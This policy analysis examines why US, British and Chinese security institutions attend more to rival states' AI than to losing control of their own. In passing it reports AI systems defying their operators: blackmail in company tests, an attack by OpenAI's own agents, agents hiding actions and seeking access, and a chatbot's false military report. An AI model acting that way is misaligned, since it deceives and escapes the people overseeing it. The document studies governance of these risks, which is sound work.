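Britain's largest difficulty is that most of the companies and armies it worries about are in other countries. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) proposes that Britain use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek global guardrails against loss of control over AI, and warns that this needs the support of both the United States and China. Both countries signed the 2023 Bletchley declaration, which mentioned problems of control. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but Britain and the United States refused.

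## What the cases share, and why rivals dominate

The table applies the four-step test to the danger that each body's own side creates.

| Case | Names the risk | Assesses it | Owner and money | Sets limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Yes for errors and accidental escalation, no for AI that resists control | Lists remedies, gives no odds or dates | Proposed officials, could not fund them | Human-only nuclear launch, already US policy |
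| U.S.-China commission, 2024 | Not for the AGI programme it proposed | No | No | No |
| US intelligence agencies, 2026 | Two sentences in the annual assessment | No published estimate | None named | No |
| Pentagon | Yes for weapons, barely for agents | Tests weapons, publishes no acceptable level of risk | An under secretary; three of ten responsible-AI posts filled | Senior review of new autonomous weapons, which it can waive |
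| Congress | Yes, including whether humans can override AI | Ordered, first report due January 2027 | Duties with little money | Pentagon must report waivers but may use models that fail tests |
| White House, since September 2026 | Yes, for agents in private laboratories | Study of "model control" under way | Clayton's task force, no announced budget | Voluntary accord that covers only companies |
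| Britain | Yes, in two MI5 speeches | Measures what models can do, not how likely they are to escape | AI Security Institute and a new MI5 centre | Nuclear pledge, and approval rules it can rewrite |
| China | Yes, in both versions of its safety framework | Barely | Internet regulator, no known budget | Nuclear pledge |

Seven of the eight have named at least some danger from their own side's AI, but none has published an estimate of how likely its own systems are to escape control. American bodies go much further on rivals. They give dates for China's ambitions and fund the response, and Congress has banned the Pentagon from using Chinese models. The gap in how the two kinds of risk are treated is fairly small in officials' statements and widest in binding rules.

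There are two exceptions. Since 2012 the Pentagon has had rules to keep autonomous weapons from hitting the wrong target, and governments have promised to keep machines out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The weapons rules are better evidence that an institution can take its own mistakes seriously, because following them takes time and money, while the nuclear promise requires little of either.

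### Mandates

The simplest explanation for the focus on rivals is that these bodies exist to monitor foreign countries. That fits the intelligence agencies and the U.S.-China commission.

Mandates explain the other cases poorly. Congress told the National Security Commission on AI to examine the risks of American military AI, but the commission gave a timescale only for the danger from China. The Pentagon is responsible for its own weapons whatever China does. Four members of the House committee on China asked about AI turning on the people who run it, although the committee has one of the narrowest mandates in Congress.

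### Threats and hazards

Security analysts usually study an enemy's intentions and abilities, but a software fault has no intentions. The American military's definition of a warning indicator leaves out such faults.

Defence departments also have a way of thinking about danger that doesn't require an enemy. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace it to Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later worked on nuclear power. Starr wanted experts to measure a risk and the public, through its institutions, to decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, with a design target far below the risk from natural hazards. Under a similar Pentagon safety standard, MIL-STD-882, engineers remove hazards where they can and compare the remaining risk with a threshold.

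So habits of analysis explain the intelligence agencies better than they explain the Pentagon, which has both traditions. MI5 fits this explanation less well, because its officers spend their careers on people with hostile intentions, yet McCallum warned about AI that might never "mean" harm. An agent that hides its actions and looks for access also behaves enough like an intruder that analysts could adapt their old methods to it, as the Institute for Security and Technology tried to do with its seven warning signs.

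Khlaaf and Myers West, who work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, blame some AI safety specialists as well as the hawks. They argue that talk of an arms race and of "speculative 'existential' risks" has let developers replace proven thresholds with vague ones of their own. Their historical and conceptual analysis can show that a term such as "safety case" means something weaker in AI than in nuclear engineering, but not that any official lowered a standard as a result. After the attack on Hugging Face, "speculative" looks too dismissive, at least for the milder kinds of loss of control. Their complaint about thresholds is a good one, and it applies to Hegseth's line on "imperfect alignment".

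### Budgets

A dangerous rival is a reason to give a department more money, while a fault in the department's own weapon is a reason to delay it. A manager who wants funding therefore has a strong incentive to talk about the rival.

"Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while officials and contractors warned about Chinese ambitions. ChatGPT's release and the war in Ukraine came in the same period, so some of the increase would probably have happened without those warnings.

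Citing a rival clearly helps a budget request, but Sacks exaggerates, and invoking China does not always work. Congress never funded the proposed Manhattan Project for AGI, and it did not meet the 2021 commission's target for research spending. Britain set up a public institute to test AI partly because of worries about the technology itself.

### Companies and the race with China

AI companies gain if officials see them as national champions and see regulation as helping China. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

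Technology companies and lobbyists now routinely argue that regulating AI would help China. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing California's SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests on powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year lobbyists used the same argument for a federal ban on state AI laws. One told Lawfare that a "state-by-state system will only slow us down". Mark Zuckerberg had told the Senate in 2018 that limits on facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In August 2026, as Rendall and colleagues note, he was still recommending "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

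OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count. The finished plan of July 2025 has only three substantive references to China, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*. The counts are not strictly comparable, because Transformer's includes every mention, but the company still had more to say about China than the government did. The plan's race framing comes mostly from its title, "Winning the Race", and from an opening quotation in which Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

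*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and they dismissed other approaches to regulation as anything from infeasible to anti-American. Leach's thematic analysis can establish which stories senators heard and who told them, but not what the senators believed afterwards. There is good reason not to assume they accepted those stories. A year after the last hearing, Blumenthal, who had chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley, who had been its senior Republican, introduced the bill that would force companies to submit their models for testing.

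Other cases count against the idea that companies got what they wanted by talking about China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state laws. California's governor did veto SB 1047, but his stated objection was that it targeted models by size and cost. Companies also want different things. Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and Anthropic wants them tighter, and each says its policy is the one that beats China.

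Much of the public evidence about AI defying its operators comes from the companies too. Clark told Congress about the blackmail tests, and OpenAI published the report on the attack by its own agents. Firms would not have disclosed these if they only wanted to keep officials focused on China.

Transformer is also a participant in the argument. The article's writer co-wrote the paper behind it, and Transformer's main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the think tanks that the article credits with shaping Biden's chip policy, as the article discloses. The lobbying it describes is well documented, but how much difference it made is harder to say. It probably helps explain why the accord with the six companies is voluntary. It explains very little about the Pentagon's own systems, where the company that insisted on limits received a supply chain label.

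### Doubt, and the missing owner

Perhaps officials wrote little about loss of control because they did not believe in it, which was a respectable position in 2024. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of Bengio's survey, found that experts broadly agreed that the systems known at the time were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of it. Some officials went further and doubted AGI altogether. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

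But doubt was not universal. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collected public statements and concluded that many American policymakers recognised the possibility of loss of control. Because the search was not systematic, it shows that the idea was circulating in Washington by 2024 but not how common it was.

A bigger problem with doubt as an explanation is that groups that expected powerful AI soon also paid little attention to loss of control. The U.S.-China commission and the Special Competitive Studies Project took AGI seriously enough to want crash programmes, but wrote almost nothing about keeping it under control. If officials ignored loss of control because they thought powerful AI was far off, the people who expected it soon should have been the most worried.

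Officials may also have thought that the problem was someone else's responsibility. Under Biden the civilian AI Safety Institute tested companies' models, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the job to the Department of Energy. A soldier or an intelligence analyst could reasonably assume that some office was handling it. Yet until October 2026 nobody in the Trump administration was responsible for the behaviour of private AI systems. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of whether the federal government could detect and respond to AI emergencies, uses loss of control as its first scenario. It lists what new authorities exist, "if any", among the factors that would affect the response.

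A civilian office could not have covered everything either. It would not normally be able to inspect an agent on a classified command network, so the Pentagon would have to do that itself.

None of these explanations works for all eight cases. Whether people have already seen a failure happen seems to matter most. American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and the weapons directive followed nine years later. Soviet satellites falsely reported American missiles in 1983, which is one reason people take the nuclear promise seriously. Loss of control had no such precedent until July 2026, and within three months there was an accord and a task force. The near miss with the Chinese ship, which the government has never confirmed, has produced no public change. This is a guess based on a handful of events, but it would also explain why officials worry so much about hackers, who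 provide new precedents every week.

### The race as an idea

Scholars worried about the language of racing long before the U.S.-China commission adopted it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a five-page conference paper, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the danger of a race from the danger of talking about one. A real race might push developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. Talk alone might do the same, because a government that keeps hearing that it is in a race may start racing. The paper is conceptual, so it offers no evidence of how often this happens.

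Ó hÉigeartaigh took this further in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the race between the United States and China began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. The actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI, agree with RAND and Chan that Beijing is not racing to AGI, and add that most of China's influential policy advisers do not think AGI is imminent.

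Like Lovely's critique of the commission, this relies on what China says in public, so it could miss a secret programme. Declared priorities can also change. Transformer notes that China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, but if American officials repeat the fiction that China is racing to build AGI for long enough, it could become true. Sacks was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the American Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant at one meeting said that its first line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes British essayists, some of whom also fear that talk of a race could bring one about, and think this matters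 more than whether the talk is accurate.

In "Mutually Assured Deregulation", Abiri accepts national security as the goal and asks whether dropping safety rules would serve it. He rejects all three assumptions this would require: that a technological lead lasts, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that the extra speed makes the country safer overall.

His best evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. But that gap is in test scores, which are weak evidence of who has the chips to run millions of copies of a model. He claims more than he can support when he suggests that good regulation often speeds up innovation, since one of the reviews of environmental regulation he cites found that its effects on competitiveness are generally small. That finding is still a good argument for having rules. He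 is a legal scholar relying on other people's measurements, and he tests the logic of a policy, not what officials privately think.

International relations scholars describe what happened to AI as "securitisation", in which officials present an issue as a threat to the nation and so win support for exceptional measures. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review, finds that the securitisation of AI largely drives the Cold War framing. Critics in that literature add that the framing exaggerates China's abilities and helps technology firms and defence contractors. Securitisation explains the urgent language but not the focus on China, because officials can also securitise a runaway AI, as McCallum has started to do.

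### Counting texts and asking officials

Very little research measures how officials weigh the two kinds of risk. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a systematic comparison of texts. It codes 44 American and Chinese documents line by line, in the original languages, and compares which risks each country's governments and companies discuss. The two countries' documents overlap at least moderately on every major category of risk except privacy, and both sets include concerns about unreliable systems.

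This suggests that official concern about a country's own AI is ordinary outside security institutions. But the study used about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, collected in April 2024, and did not formally measure agreement between coders. Its American government texts relied heavily on Biden's executive order, which Trump has since revoked. The researchers also did not code for whose AI would cause the harm, so the study can't show whether concern about rivals displaces other concerns.

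Survey evidence is even thinner. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found only one earlier study of what American policymakers think about AI. That study surveyed 690 local officials on topics such as autonomous vehicles and surgery, so its results aren't evidence of what the Joint Chiefs think.

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security leaders for *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI. Many of the concerns were about whether armed forces could absorb AI at all. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, compared AI to a feast in front of someone whose jaw is wired shut. Others feared cyberattacks, biological weapons, authoritarian governments, or AI that leaves too little time to decide.

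Some interviewees worried about removing human judgement from critical decisions, which is close to the gradual kind of loss of control. But in the chapter on the interviews, a state losing control of its AI comes up only in a summary of *Superintelligence Strategy*. The researchers chose whom to interview and what to quote, and they work for a company that sells AI to governments. Still, the interviews support the idea that doubt played a part. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, said that decision-makers were torn between claims that "this will end the human race" and that "this can't add 4 digit numbers".

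Biden officials were blunter in background conversations with Axios, saying they calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI. Axios paraphrased their view as "Nothing else matters." Yet the same administration wrote the October 2024 framework, which banned some uses of AI by its own agencies and required tests for others. Officials' statements to reporters are therefore a poor guide to the rules they write, and the same caution applies to Hegseth's talk of an arms race.

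### The case for watching rivals

The critics of race talk are mostly right about AGI, but that doesn't make security bodies wrong to spend most of their time on foreign states. Much of the harm is already happening, from state-backed hacking to the extraction of abilities from American models. Vice President Vance, whose Paris speech Abiri quotes, said that authoritarian regimes "have stolen and used AI to strengthen their military, intelligence, and surveillance capabilities".

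None of this depends on China wanting AGI. An army can do a lot of damage with drones, targeting software and good hackers. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that competition between the United States and China is inevitable for now. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, rejects the idea of a single finish line in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, but the two countries can compete without one. Ferguson sees two real races, one between companies and one between superpowers.

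A rival can also exploit neglect, and an ordinary fault can't. If the United States stops guarding its power grid, Russian hackers will notice and attack it, but a bug in an American logistics program doesn't get worse because nobody is looking for it. So it makes sense to give adversaries more attention than their share of past accidents would suggest. This argument is weaker if AI systems learn to exploit weak oversight, as people who worry about loss of control expect.

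A threat assessment may also focus on China simply because each office is doing its own job. Signals intelligence agencies are better than anyone else at catching foreign hackers, but they have no special skill at working out why a language model gives deceptive answers. Engineers at AI companies and at bodies like the British institute are better placed to do that.

Some defenders go further and argue that American leadership is itself the safety policy. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race* lists AI malfunctions among the dangers that call for cooperation, but it doubts that China is a "responsible co-pilot" and concludes that American leadership is the essential condition for averting such risks. This argument might hold for standards, since the country with the best models has a lot of influence over how everyone else tests theirs.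 It is much less convincing for malfunctions, as the summer's accidents showed.

The division of labour is the best of these arguments, and it largely excuses the intelligence agencies for writing mostly about foreigners, but it doesn't excuse them from checking their own chatbots. It also doesn't apply to the Pentagon, which buys AI, runs it on classified networks and is often the only body that can see when it fails.

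Guarding against spies also makes faults harder to report, because an engineer who finds one in a classified system has fewer people to tell. In one of the studies that Hatz reviews, Zaidi and Dafoe draw on the early nuclear years to argue that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's ability to deliberate.

A strong focus on rivals can make a department's own errors more dangerous. If officers are primed to look for Chinese ships carrying nuclear parts, a chatbot's false report of one matches what they already half expect. CNN's sources did not say this is why the report got as far as it did, but a false report about a Norwegian ship would probably have faced more questions as it moved up the chain of command.
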